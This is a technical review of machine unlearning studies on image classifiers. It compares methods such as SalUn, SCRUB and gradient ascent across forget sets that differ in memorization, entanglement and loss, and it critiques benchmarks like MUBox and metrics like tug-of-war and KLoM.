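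Zhao and colleagues describe this as an inverse trend, with relabelling improving as memorization rises. ToW-MIA scores follow this trend, with SalUn rising from 0.05 to 0.67 to 0.96, but ToW scores follow it only partly, since both methods score lowest on the medium group.

The exception also disappears on CIFAR-100, where SalUn scored 0.964, 0.564 and 0.538 on the three groups, the same downward trend as the other methods. Its forget accuracy on the low group was 99.9%, the same as retraining, so it did not over-forget there. NegGrad+ had the highest score on all three groups. The CIFAR-10 result therefore does not show that relabelling suits memorized data in general.

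For CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues recommend doing nothing for forget sets with low memorization, fine-tuning for medium and SalUn for high. Fine-tuning is a doubtful choice for medium memorization, because SCRUB scores better in their detailed results (0.923 versus 0.884).

They also checked whether the unlearned and retrained models gave the same answers to the same images, since models with equal accuracy can still give different answers. For most methods, the share of differing predictions rose with memorization, as the ToW scores would suggest. But this check gives little support to SalUn's win on the high group. SalUn's predictions differed from the retrained model's on 8.0% of examples, compared with 7.3% for the original model. These percentages must cover many images outside the forget set, since the original and retrained models disagree on at least three quarters of the forget set.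 SalUn probably fixed many of those disagreements and created new ones elsewhere.

### Which images are hardest to forget?

Fan and colleagues call ordinary images the worst case, while Zhao and colleagues find them the easiest. Their experimental results agree much better than these descriptions suggest.

The results conflict because the two groups score unlearning differently. In their search, Fan and colleagues count correct answers after unlearning as a failure, while Zhao and colleagues measure how far the unlearned model is from a retrained one.

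Both studies find that relabelling fails on ordinary images. After unlearning with SalUn, the membership attack classified 96% of the forgotten images as unseen in each study, when the correct figure was 0% in one and 1% in the other. Fan and colleagues suggest that relabelling changes a model's behaviour most when the forget set consists mainly of "common-case data points".

Results for atypical images also seem to conflict. Fine-tuning did best on Fan and colleagues' high-loss set, where the relabelling methods had larger gaps, but SalUn did best on Zhao and colleagues' most memorized images. Differences between the forget sets may explain this conflict too. The retrained model classified 57% of the high-loss images correctly, between the figures for Zhao and colleagues' medium-memorization group (74%) and high-memorization group (23%). Fine-tuning also beat SalUn on the medium group. This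 explanation relies on the accuracy of retrained models, and comparing the images' memorization scores would test it directly.

### Overlap between the forget set and the retain set

Zhao and colleagues' second factor is entanglement between the forgotten and retained images. A network turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that its final layer uses to choose a class. If a forgotten image and a retained image have similar embeddings, changing the network's answer for one is likely to change its answer for the other.

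They measure this for a whole forget set with an entanglement score:

$$ES = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\|\phi_i-\mu_R\|^2 + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}\|\phi_j-\mu_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\|\mu_R-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_S-\mu\|^2\right)}.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ in the original model, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the average embeddings of the retain and forget sets, and $\mu$ is the average over all the training data. The numerator measures how spread out each set is, and the denominator measures how far apart their centres are. A high score means the sets are spread out and have nearly the same centre.

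Suppose the two sets are the same size and each embedding is a single number with a variance of 4 within each set. If the centres are 4 apart, each is 2 from the overall average, and the score is $8/4 = 2$. If they are 1 apart, the score is $8/0.25 = 32$.

The formula doesn't provide a way to find a forget set with a given score, so Zhao and colleagues sorted all images by distance from $\mu$ and took the 3,000 farthest as the low-entanglement set. For the medium and high sets, they took blocks of 3,000 further down the list. The resulting scores on CIFAR-10 were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

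Every method had a lower ToW on the high-entanglement set than on the low-entanglement set, on every dataset and network tested. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB's score fell only from 0.944 to 0.920, but SalUn's fell from 0.783 to 0.618 and Random-label's from 0.767 to 0.443. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when relabelling trains the network to assign a wrong class to a forgotten image, the network also assigns that class to nearby retained images, which lowers retain accuracy.

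SalUn's results on CIFAR-10 don't fit that explanation. Its retain accuracy rose with entanglement, from 91.4% to 96.2% to almost 100%. Its ToW fell because it over-forgot. Its forget accuracy on the high set was 40.7%, compared with 77.3% for retraining. Random-label's retain accuracy did fall, from 95.4% to 91.9%, but it over-forgot the high set even more than SalUn did.

Leaving the original model unchanged can't damage the retained data, but its ToW also fell on the more "entangled" sets, from 0.944 to 0.759 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.933 to 0.331 on Tiny ImageNet with VGG-16. The retrained model must therefore differ more from the original on those images, as it would if they were more heavily memorized. The average memorization score did rise across the three CIFAR-10 sets, from 0.08 to 0.13 to 0.39. Memorization probably causes some of the difficulty that Zhao and colleagues attribute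 to entanglement.

The memorization groups have a similar problem in the other direction, because all three are highly entangled. On CIFAR-10, their entanglement scores were about 21,100, 32,800 and 14,700 for low, medium and high memorization. Even the lowest is nine times that of the "high" entanglement set. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the two factors are distinct, which seems right, since the most memorized group is the least entangled of the three. But the experiments never vary one factor while holding the other fixed, so they can't show how much each contributes or what happens when both are high.

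Part of the problem is that the score depends on averages. A forget set drawn evenly from every class will have a centre near $\mu$, and so a huge score, whether its images are typical or unusual. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, make a similar criticism and add a measure based on how far the embeddings in one set must move to match the other. Using a nearly identical version of the original formula on CIFAR-100, they got scores of only 32, 95 and 31 for low, medium and high memorization, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found scores in the tens of thousands. The medium group was the most entangled in both studies, but the raw scores clearly can't be compared across setups.

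Later work better supports the idea that overlap causes damage. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) derives conditions under which forgetting updates harm retained performance, and finds that they do so when the forget and retain sets are strongly aligned. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) finds that the retained examples most correlated with the forget set are the most vulnerable. Its method first forgets while protecting less related examples, then repairs accuracy on the closely related ones. For language models, *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports that more entangled examples also tend to be more memorized. This agrees with the rise in average memorization across Zhao and colleagues' entanglement sets, but not with the ordering of their memorization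 groups.

### Splitting a mixed forget set

A real set of deletion requests usually contains both ordinary and unusual data. If different methods suit different images, it makes sense to divide the forget set before unlearning. Zhao and colleagues call this approach RUM, for Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm.

The test of RUM used a forget set with 1,000 images each of low, medium and high memorization. RUM unlearns the low part first, treating the other two as data to keep for now. It then unlearns the medium part from the resulting network, still keeping the high part, and finishes with the high part. RUM can use the same unlearning method for all three parts or a different one for each.

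Any improvement might come simply from working in smaller batches. As a control, Zhao and colleagues also split the same 3,000 images into three random parts and unlearned those in sequence. These are the ToW scores on CIFAR-10:

| Method | All at once | Random split | Split by memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
| $\ell_1$-sparse | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
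| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |

The random split never helped, and it clearly hurt three of the methods. Smaller batches therefore can't explain the gains, and the sorting itself matters. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, where NegGrad+'s score rose from 0.861 to 0.921 when the forget set was split by memorization and fell to 0.613 when it was split at random.

Full RUM, which uses a different method for each part, did nothing to the low part, fine-tuned for the medium part and applied SalUn to the high part. It scored 0.965 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.849 for plain fine-tuning and 0.731 for plain SalUn. Most of that improvement comes from the split, because fine-tuning for each of the three parts in sequence scored 0.937. With only three runs of each, the 95% confidence intervals for this version and full RUM overlap.

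SalUn gains from the sequence because its first step lowers accuracy on the low-memorization images too far, and that accuracy recovers while SalUn works on the other parts. The continued training on similar retained images probably teaches the network to recognize them again. Reversing the order gave almost the same ToW (0.881 instead of 0.887) but weakened privacy, as the gap in membership attack scores grew from 3 points to 22.

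To get these numbers, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the settings at every step to keep the network's accuracy close to that of a retrained model. Someone handling a real deletion request would have no such model to compare with. On the mixed forget set, ToW also measures only total accuracy, so errors in different parts can cancel out, as they can on a random forget set.

Doing nothing to the low-memorization part of the forget set saves time, and most training images are barely memorized. But doing nothing may not be an acceptable response to a deletion request, because a stronger membership attack might still find a difference.

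### A cheaper substitute for memorization scores

RUM needs memorization scores, which take extremely long to compute. In *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, Zhao and Triantafillou (2024) compare the time needed to compute the scores, and several substitutes, with the time needed to retrain. Their percentages imply that computing the scores took about 940 times as long as one retraining on CIFAR-10 and about 3,300 times as long on CIFAR-100. The scores can be reused for many deletion requests, but it would take a great many to justify computing them.

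The best substitute is the network's average confidence during training, which is the probability it gives to an image's true label, recorded after each pass through the data and averaged at the end. A network quickly becomes and stays confident about a plain pigeon, but it may learn a mislabelled one only near the end of training. Low average confidence therefore suggests high memorization. The rank correlation between confidence and memorization was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Recording the confidence took 17% and 8% of the time needed for retraining, respectively.

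The drawback is that someone has to record it during the original training. If nobody did, a method called holdout retraining can instead train the finished network briefly on the test data and measure how much the network's prediction for each training image changes. The method is at least as fast but less accurate, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.62.

Confidence also predicts memorization in vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches. In *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026) found correlations of −0.79 to −0.90 between the two. They also found the same long-tailed pattern, in which a few images are heavily memorized and most are not.

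When Zhao and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 forget set by confidence, fine-tuning improved from 0.731 to 0.927 and SCRUB from 0.802 to 0.945, but SalUn worsened from 0.859 to 0.737.

Plain SalUn scored lower than plain fine-tuning on the forget set chosen by memorization, but higher on the one chosen by confidence. SalUn's score rose from 0.731 to 0.859, while fine-tuning's fell from 0.849 to 0.731. Both sets had 3,000 images, taken from the bottom, middle and top of a ranking, and the two rankings were strongly correlated. But the confidence-based set was harder for a retrained model, which got 50% of it right instead of 64%.

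### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Tang and Khanna ask whether a different way of training helps with memorized data. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ with a low loss $L$. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, looks for weights where the loss also stays low after any small change $\epsilon$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon).$$

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) tends to prevent a network from memorizing noise, but Tang and Khanna prove that, in a simplified two-layer network, this protection holds only for the retained data. When unlearning uses gradient ascent on the forget set, SAM fits the noise in those examples about as much as ordinary training does. SAM still helps because it learns the useful patterns in the retained data faster, so the network can tolerate stronger forgetting.

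They tested this on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with ResNet-50, using forget sets of about 5% of the data with low, medium and high memorization. They also changed the tug-of-war score by dropping the absolute values, so that a network is no longer penalized for beating the retrained model's test accuracy. That is reasonable for test accuracy, but the change also rewards over-forgetting. SalUn's result on the least memorized CIFAR-10 images, worth 0.774 in the original version, would be worth

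$$(1+0.18433)(1-0.00004)(1-0.05057) \approx 1.12$$

in theirs, which is better than retraining itself. Their scores are therefore not comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues, especially on typical images, where there is the most room to over-forget.

These are some of Tang and Khanna's ImageNet results, where unlearning starts from a network with ordinary training. Their NegGrad method is listed in the table as NegGrad+ because it also trains on the retain set.

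| Method | Low memorization | Medium memorization | High memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad+ | 0.885 | 0.842 | 0.788 |
| NegGrad+ with SAM | 0.928 | 0.830 | 0.779 |
| SalUn | 0.950 | 0.718 | 0.450 |
| Sharp MinMax with SAM | 0.900 | 0.868 | 0.865 |

SAM helped NegGrad+ on the least memorized images and slightly hurt it on the other two groups. Tang and Khanna report that SAM consistently improves existing methods. The averages over the three groups mostly support this, but they don't show the differences between groups. On CIFAR-100, an adaptive version of SAM raised SCRUB's score from 0.127 to 0.976 on the least memorized group and lowered it from 0.584 to 0.503 on the most memorized group.

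SalUn did worst on the most memorized ImageNet images, the opposite of its result on CIFAR-10. The changed score can't explain this difference, because it can only make over-forgetting look better. The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 results together suggest that SalUn's success on memorized CIFAR-10 images is an exception.

Tang and Khanna noticed that ordinary training often reached a lower forget accuracy than SAM, apparently because it overfits the forget set more. Their method, Sharp MinMax, therefore assigns the weights most relevant to the forget set to forgetting and deliberately overfits them, while the remaining weights learn from the retain set with SAM. Most of its gain over NegGrad+ on ImageNet is on the high-memorization group, where it scored 0.865 against 0.788. Over-forgetting is less likely to explain a gain there, because a retrained model already gets many of those images wrong.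 On the low-memorization group, Sharp MinMax scored less than NegGrad+ with SAM, so a network's owner would still need to know which kind of data they were deleting to choose between the two.

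## The same methods on low-loss, random and high-loss images

Matching an unlearning method to a forget set requires a quick way to tell ordinary images from memorized ones. One of the fastest is to measure the trained network's loss on each image, which takes one pass through the training data. *MUBox*, a benchmark of 23 unlearning methods, uses this loss to build two of its tests. It runs the same methods on the 1,000 training images with the lowest loss, on 1,000 random images and on the 1,000 with the highest loss.

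They call the low-loss images the "worst case" because a network can classify them correctly without having trained on them. They call the high-loss images the "best case" because they expected a network to forget them easily. But most of the methods ended up furthest from retraining when the high-loss images were the ones to forget.

### One network and three forget sets

The benchmark has six scenarios. Besides the three above, the researchers removed part of one class, a whole class, or poisoned images. Most of the tests start from the same image classifier, which gets every CIFAR-10 training image right and 93.2% of the test images. The main score is the difference in forget accuracy between the unlearned network and a retrained one. It is positive when the unlearned network still gets too many forgotten images right and negative when it gets too few right.

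This section includes several methods not described earlier. First-order and Second-order use the forgotten images to calculate a correction to the weights. PGU is a gradient ascent method that limits its steps to directions that should barely affect the retained data. Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate an untrained network on the forget set and the original network on everything else. SSD shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set. MSG resets some of the weights and then trains on the retain set. L-CODEC selects a subset of weights to change for each forgotten image.

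The first row of the table gives the retrained network's forget accuracy in per cent. The other rows give each method's gap to it in percentage points, with test accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Low-loss images | Random images | High-loss images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained (forget accuracy) | 93.1 (92.8) | 90.1 (92.9) | 67.3 (92.8) |
| Doing nothing | +6.9 (93.2) | +9.9 (93.2) | +32.7 (93.2) |
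| Second-order | +6.9 (93.2) | +9.9 (93.2) | +32.5 (93.2) |
| SCRUB | +6.9 (93.0) | +9.9 (93.3) | +31.9 (93.1) |
| $\ell_1$-sparse | +6.9 (92.9) | +9.9 (92.8) | +30.2 (92.7) |
| PGU | +6.9 (92.5) | +4.6 (92.8) | +25.8 (92.9) |
| First-order | +6.9 (91.8) | +9.7 (92.9) | +20.7 (91.1) |
| Bad Teacher | +6.3 (92.3) | +8.6 (92.4) | +13.4 (92.1) |
| SalUn | +6.9 (92.8) | +8.5 (92.6) | +8.6 (92.2) |
| Boundary shrinking | −8.6 (86.1) | +9.9 (93.2) | +30.8 (92.7) |
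| MSG | −15.0 (82.8) | −2.2 (84.2) | −5.9 (83.6) |
| SSD | −26.9 (82.0) | −38.1 (50.1) | −26.7 (65.4) |
| L-CODEC | +1.8 (68.4) | −54.0 (69.6) | −23.2 (74.0) |

### The ceiling set by doing nothing

The repeated +6.9 in the first column follows from simple arithmetic. Let $a_u$ and $a_r$ be the forget accuracies of the unlearned and retrained networks, in per cent, and let $g = a_u - a_r$ be the gap. Since $a_u$ lies between 0 and 100,

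$$-a_r \;\le\; g \;\le\; 100 - a_r.$$

The original network classifies every forgotten image correctly, so leaving it unchanged gives the largest possible positive gap. That gap is $100 - 93.1 = 6.9$ points on the low-loss set and 32.7 points on the high-loss set. A method that removes too little can therefore have a gap almost five times as large on the high-loss set.

Seven methods leave forget accuracy unchanged on the low-loss images: PGU, SCRUB, SalUn, $\ell_1$-sparse, First-order, Second-order and Unrolling. On the high-loss images, the same seven range from +8.6 for SalUn to +32.5 for Second-order. A benchmark with only low-loss images would have shown no difference in forget accuracy between these methods.

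The ranking of methods also changes between the random and the high-loss images. Of the 17 methods that start from the shared network, 12 keep test accuracy above 85% for all three forget sets. Among those 12, PGU comes closest to the retrained network's forget accuracy on random images. On high-loss images, PGU drops to sixth and SalUn moves from third to first.

All 12 have their largest gap on the high-loss set, though for SalUn the difference from the random set is only 0.1 points. The other five methods, including MSG, SSD and L-CODEC, damage the network on every set and show no common pattern.

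High-loss images are still easier to forget in one sense, because some methods lower accuracy on them more. SalUn's network gets 24% of them wrong, but almost none of the low-loss images. To match retraining on the high-loss images, SalUn needed to lower forget accuracy by 32.7 points, and it lowered it by 24.1, or 74% of the required drop. Bad Teacher achieved 59% of the required drop, First-order 37%, PGU 21% and SCRUB 2%. On the low-loss images, Bad Teacher achieved only 9%. The methods that respond more to high-loss images still finish further from the target on them, because the required drop is so much larger.

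The word "easy" fits high-loss images if forgetting an image means that the network starts to misclassify it. *LoReUn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and found that the forgotten images had a higher average loss under the original network than the rest. It therefore calls the tenth of the data with the highest loss "easy" and the images with the lowest loss "hard".

Their method therefore gives low-loss images more weight during unlearning. Each forgotten image's weight is proportional to $e^{-\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is its loss and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With $\tau = 1$, an image with a loss of 0.01 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a loss of 2.01.

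The version of the weighting that recalculates the loss during unlearning slightly reduced the average gap on random CIFAR-10 images, even though the weighting seems backwards if the aim is to match retraining. Over ten runs, the gap fell from 1.40 to 1.33 points for SalUn and from 1.29 to 1.05 for a method that combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set. As the network's loss on an image rises, the weight falls, so the method stops trying to forget images that the network already gets wrong. The gain may come more from limiting over-forgetting in this way than from extra effort on "hard" images.

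### Did every method fail on the low-loss images?

MUBox concludes that all the methods fail to unlearn the low-loss images effectively, and that SSD and MSG best balance forgetting with preserving the network. The first claim is half right. The seven tied methods left forget accuracy unchanged, while a retrained network would have got 69 of the 1,000 images wrong, but that is a small failure. MUBox also treats the retrained network's high accuracy on these images as further evidence that they are hard to unlearn. The other methods are judged against retraining, so its accuracy can't show a failure to unlearn.

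The praise for SSD and MSG is harder to justify. SSD classified 66.2% of the low-loss images correctly and MSG 78.1%, against a target of 93.1%. Both networks also lost more than 10 points of accuracy on the retained images and about 10 on the test images. Zhao and colleagues' tug-of-war score multiplies together how close a network is to the target accuracy on the forget, retained and test images. On these figures, SSD scores 0.58 and MSG 0.67, while leaving the original network unchanged scores 0.93. SSD and MSG look good here only if lower forget accuracy is always better, even below the target.

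Forget accuracy can also mislead in the other direction, since ranking by it alone would put a damaged network first on all three sets. On the low-loss set, L-CODEC has the smallest gap from the target forget accuracy, at 1.8 points, but its network gets only 68% of the test images right, and the method took about eight times as long as retraining. It damaged the network so much that forget accuracy happened to end up near the target. On the random and high-loss sets, MSG has the smallest gap, but its test accuracy is below 85%.

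Of the seven tied methods, SalUn stands apart under a membership attack. The attack, one of five in MUBox, uses the network's confidence in the right answer. It labels none of the low-loss images as unseen before unlearning and 12.1% of them after retraining. The figure is below 1% for the other six tied methods but 53.2% for SalUn. SalUn has made the network unsure about ordinary pictures without changing its answers, as it did on the searched worst-case sets.

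Another of the attacks labels an image as unseen when the network misclassifies it, so its score equals unlearning accuracy and adds no information.

A stricter goal could justify the conclusion that everything fails. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) uses four purpose-built datasets to study unlearning when the training set contains near-copies of the data to forget. Many methods remove the requested sample but leave the influence of its near-copies, and even retraining forgets less than one might expect. Someone who wants certain content gone can fairly object to this, though the remedy would be to add the near-copies to the forget set.

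### Why did retraining miss any low-loss images?

In the search by Fan and colleagues, a network retrained without the selected images classified all of them correctly. The low-loss set was supposed to contain the same kind of image, but a network retrained without that set classified 93.1% of it correctly. The size of the set can't explain the difference, because the sets found by the search gave nearly the same result with 500 images as with 10,000.

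The most likely explanation, though it is an inference, is that a low final loss is a weak sign that an image is typical. The original network's loss is low even on most images it has memorized, so only tiny differences separate the images with the lowest loss, and some memorized images probably end up in the low-loss set. The searched sets mostly avoid this problem because Fan and colleagues kept training new networks against the selected images.

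The less compute-intensive substitutes for memorization scores fit this explanation. The two that Zhao and Triantafillou found to track memorization best are average confidence and a record of whether the network classified the image correctly. Both use the network's predictions for an image throughout training, rather than only those of the finished network.

The retrained network's accuracy supports the same conclusion. It classified 93.1% of the low-loss images and 92.8% of the test images correctly, so the supposedly most representative training images were about as easy for it as new ones. Its accuracy on the random set was lower, at 90.1%, but that difference is also somewhat uncertain, because with 1,000 images chance alone moves an accuracy of this size by nearly a point in either direction. The 67.3% on high-loss images is much too low for chance to explain.

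The low-loss images may come mostly from a few easy classes. Counting their labels would show whether they do. With two methods, forgetting them affected test accuracy more like forgetting 1,000 images from one class than like forgetting random images. Boundary shrinking left test accuracy at 93.2% after forgetting random images, 86.1% after low-loss images and 82.8% after single-class images. SSD left it at about 82% after forgetting either the low-loss or the single-class set, but only 50% after the random set.

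### Copied settings and single runs

MUBox kept the settings from each method's original paper. Its results show how a method performs when someone downloads it and runs it unchanged, but they are a poor guide to how well the method can perform. MSG and CT came from the NeurIPS competition on age prediction. CT rearranges the network's weights and then trains on the retain set.

MSG and CT look very different when carefully tuned. In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods on random forget sets, trying 300 combinations of settings for each and testing the best one on ten separately trained networks. MSG and CT ranked among the best overall. On CIFAR-10, CT kept 100% accuracy on the retained images, and its test accuracy was 81%, compared with 87% for retraining. In MUBox's random test, CT's network got only 67% of the retained images and 66% of the test images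 right, so much of its failure there probably comes from its settings. However, Cadet and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, tuned each method towards the accuracy of retrained networks.

MUBox also gives a single figure for each result, with no spread over repeated runs. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, show why that matters, and why running the unlearning method several times on one network doesn't fix it. If a benchmark trains $I$ networks and runs the method $J$ times on each, the variance of the average score is

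$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ comes from differences between the original networks and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ from randomness in the method. Increasing $J$ shrinks only the second term.

SSD's results are among the most variable. With its published code, the variance in retain accuracy averaged about 120 between networks and 40 between unlearning runs on the same network. An average of ten runs on one network would therefore have a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with 4 for one run on each of ten networks. Random relabelling was far steadier, with variances below 0.2. Lanyon and colleagues also found a fault in SSD's code that distorts its estimates of which weights matter. Their image tests removed whole classes or subclasses, so these variances may not apply when the forgotten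 images are scattered across classes. Still, SSD's test accuracies of 82%, 50% and 65% in MUBox could depend heavily on the particular network used.

Three methods don't belong in the comparison because they start from weaker networks. SISA, which splits the data among several smaller models, starts with a test accuracy of about 84%, and Fisher and NTK start at about 81%.

One entry for the retrained network also looks wrong. Its forget accuracy on the high-loss images is 67.3%, so the attack that counts wrong answers should give 32.7%, but the published figure is 61.8%, which would mean a forget accuracy of 38.2%. The other methods' gaps use 67.3%, and their attack scores agree with those gaps, but this doesn't establish which figure is right. If the retrained network's forget accuracy were 38.2%, every positive gap on the high-loss set would grow by 29.1 points, putting the set even further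 from a best case. The methods that forget too little would stay in the same order, but MSG would go from slightly over-forgetting to under-forgetting by 23 points.

The entropy attack, which uses how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes, labels all of the high-loss images as unseen before any unlearning and 60.4% of them after retraining. The original network's predictions on these training images were already so uncertain that the attack classified them as unseen. An unlearning method that keeps the share labeled unseen near 100% may look private, but it is further from the retrained network than one that lowers the share to 60%.

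### Forgetting a whole class

The MUBox researchers note that most unlearning studies delete a whole class. They did the same with all 5,000 airplane pictures, using the same shared network. The network retrained without these pictures gets none of them right, so every additional wrong answer brings the unlearned network closer to the retrained one, and the absolute score and the gap agree. Leaving the network unchanged gives a gap of the full 100 points.

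The table compares the gaps with those on the 1,000 random images. Test accuracy after deleting the class is in brackets. The target is 84.2% because a tenth of the test images show airplanes.

| Method | Random images | Whole class |
|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | +9.9 | 0.0 (83.6) |
| SSD | −38.1 | 0.0 (83.8) |
| SalUn | +8.5 | +3.5 (84.3) |
| PGU | +4.6 | +85.1 (90.7) |
| $\ell_1$-sparse | +9.9 | +97.0 (91.8) |
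| Second-order | +9.9 | +100.0 (93.2) |

SCRUB did nothing useful for random images but removed the whole class perfectly. SSD also succeeded in removing the class, although it had severely damaged the network when the images were random. PGU was the best of the methods that preserve the network on random images, but one of the worst on the class. Whether a study recommended SSD would therefore depend on whether it tested whole classes or random images.

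SSD's success may come from a tendency to delete whole classes, even when it is used to remove only part of one. When the researchers removed 1,000 of the 5,000 airplane pictures, the retrained network still recognized 93.4% of the removed pictures, but SSD's network recognized none. SSD seems to have erased the remaining airplanes too. Its accuracy on the retained images fell to 91.3%, and a network that got all 4,000 remaining airplanes wrong (8.2% of those images) and everything else right would score 91.8%.

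The whole-class results also depend on settings. Li and colleagues ran $\ell_1$-sparse on the same dataset with a ResNet-18, searched for a good learning rate and averaged over all ten classes. They measured a forget accuracy of 0%, compared with 97% in MUBox. After fine-tuning, the model still classified 66.4% of the deleted class correctly. When the images to forget were chosen at random, fine-tuning was within 5 points of retraining.

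Poisoned labels fall somewhere between scattered images and whole classes. MUBox swapped labels between pairs of classes, such as airplanes and trucks, for 2,500 or 5,000 training images, then tried to unlearn those images. With 2,500, SCRUB was among the most effective methods, although it had barely changed the network's answers on high-loss images. The swaps follow a rule, so the poisoned images reinforce one another's wrong labels, and a method may be able to remove that rule more easily than the effects of a thousand unrelated, unusual images. Results also depended on the number of swapped labels. PGU restored test accuracy with 2,500 but not with 5,000, while $\ell_1$-sparse left the wrong labels in place with 2,500 and gave the best balance with 5,000.

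## Gradient ascent when forgotten and retained data are correlated

SCRUB and PGU both use gradient ascent, and in MUBox each did well on some forget sets and badly on others. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) argue that gradient ascent itself is to blame, because when forgotten and retained images have a lot in common, it often leaves the network further from a retrained one than it was before unlearning.

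They concentrate on plain gradient ascent and on descent-ascent, which alternates it with ordinary training on the retain set.

### Random forget sets should look like test data

To a retrained network, the images in a random forget set are simply new examples from the same source as the test images. Let $a_S$ be the retrained network's accuracy on the forget set $S$, and $a_T$ its expected accuracy on new data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that

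$$\Pr\big[\,|a_T - a_S| \ge t\,\big] \le 2e^{-2|S|t^2}.$$

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value.

Suppose the forget set has 5,000 random images and the retrained network gets 93% of new images right. The chance that its forget accuracy differs from 93% by 3 points or more is at most $2e^{-9}$, or about 1 in 4,000. The original network gets all 5,000 right, so its forget accuracy is about 7 points above the retrained network's. A method that lowers forget accuracy to 80% ends up about 13 points below the retrained network, further away than the original network was, even though unlearning accuracy has risen from 0% to 20%.

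Real networks retrained without the forgotten data can still classify it about as accurately as test data. *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that a ResNet-18 retrained without a random half of CIFAR-10 correctly classified 89.0% of the forgotten images and 89.2% of the test images.

The lemma is weak for very small sets. With 10 images, it still allows a one-in-three chance of a 30-point difference. It also doesn't apply to deliberately selected forget sets. A retrained network classified only 23% of the most memorized CIFAR-10 images correctly, so an unlearning method should push accuracy on those images far below test accuracy.

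Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also conclude that lowering accuracy on a random forget set inevitably harms test performance. The lemma doesn't imply this, because it describes only the retrained network. Lowering forget accuracy from 100% to 93% would be an improvement, and the lemma doesn't rule out doing so with no loss of test accuracy. PGU came fairly close to this in MUBox, lowering accuracy on the random forget set by 5.3 points and test accuracy by only 0.4 points.

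Gradient ascent without such restraints is much more destructive. In *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025), it left a network with an average accuracy of 40.4% on 5,000 random forgotten images, 39.8% on retained images and 34.9% on test images. Accuracy varied widely across the three runs, with standard deviations of about 23 points, but the average fell on all three sets of images.

### Comparing distributions of outputs

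Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compare networks image by image rather than by accuracy, using a stricter measure called KLoM ("KL divergence of margins"). *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure. A network's *margin* on an image is how strongly it favours the correct class over the others.

For each image, KLoM compares the margins of 100 retrained networks with those of 100 networks that have gone through unlearning. It sorts both groups of margins into 20 bins and computes

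$$\text{KLoM}(x) = \sum_b p_b \ln\frac{p_b}{q_b},$$

where $p_b$ is the share of retrained networks in bin $b$ and $q_b$ is the share of unlearned ones. A score of zero means that the two histograms match. If the retrained networks split evenly between two bins and the unlearned ones split 90 to 10, the score is about 0.51. If the histograms don't overlap at all, the formula would divide by zero, so Georgiev and colleagues give empty bins a share of 0.00001. This caps the score at about 12.

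Both groups of researchers mainly report the 95th percentile, the score that 95% of images don't exceed. They calculate it separately for forgotten, retained and held-out images.

KLoM has an advantage over membership attacks, which a ruined network can pass because it treats forgotten and new images alike. Georgiev and colleagues found that gradient ascent could get a nearly perfect result on one strong attack by lowering accuracy on new images by about 20%. Such a network would score badly on KLoM because its outputs would differ from those of retrained networks, which aren't ruined.

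### Nine forget sets

Georgiev and colleagues also built the forget sets that both studies use. They trained 20,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training image affects the prediction for every training image, including itself. In the resulting 50,000 by 50,000 table, the diagonal entries give each image's effect on itself, which is its memorization score. The other entries measure overlap between images by their influence on one another, whereas Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score uses positions in embedding space.

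Three of the nine sets are random. To choose the other six, Georgiev and colleagues calculated the table's first two principal components, which are its strongest patterns, and picked the images that fit each pattern best. The selected images tend to form coherent groups, such as dogs facing the same way.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for ResNet-9 networks. For each method and forget set, Georgiev and colleagues chose the settings with the best KLoM on the forgotten images.

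| Forget set | Gradient ascent | SCRUB | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random | 88.3 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
| 100 random | 88.5 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| 500 random | 88.3 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| 10 from first component | 87.9 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
| 100 from first component | 88.1 | 82.0 | 88.5 |
| 500 from both ends of first component | 84.2 | 85.7 | 88.4 |
| 10 from second component | 88.0 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
| 100 from second component | 88.3 | 81.6 | 88.4 |
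| 500 from both ends of second component | 10.9 | 85.4 | 88.5 |

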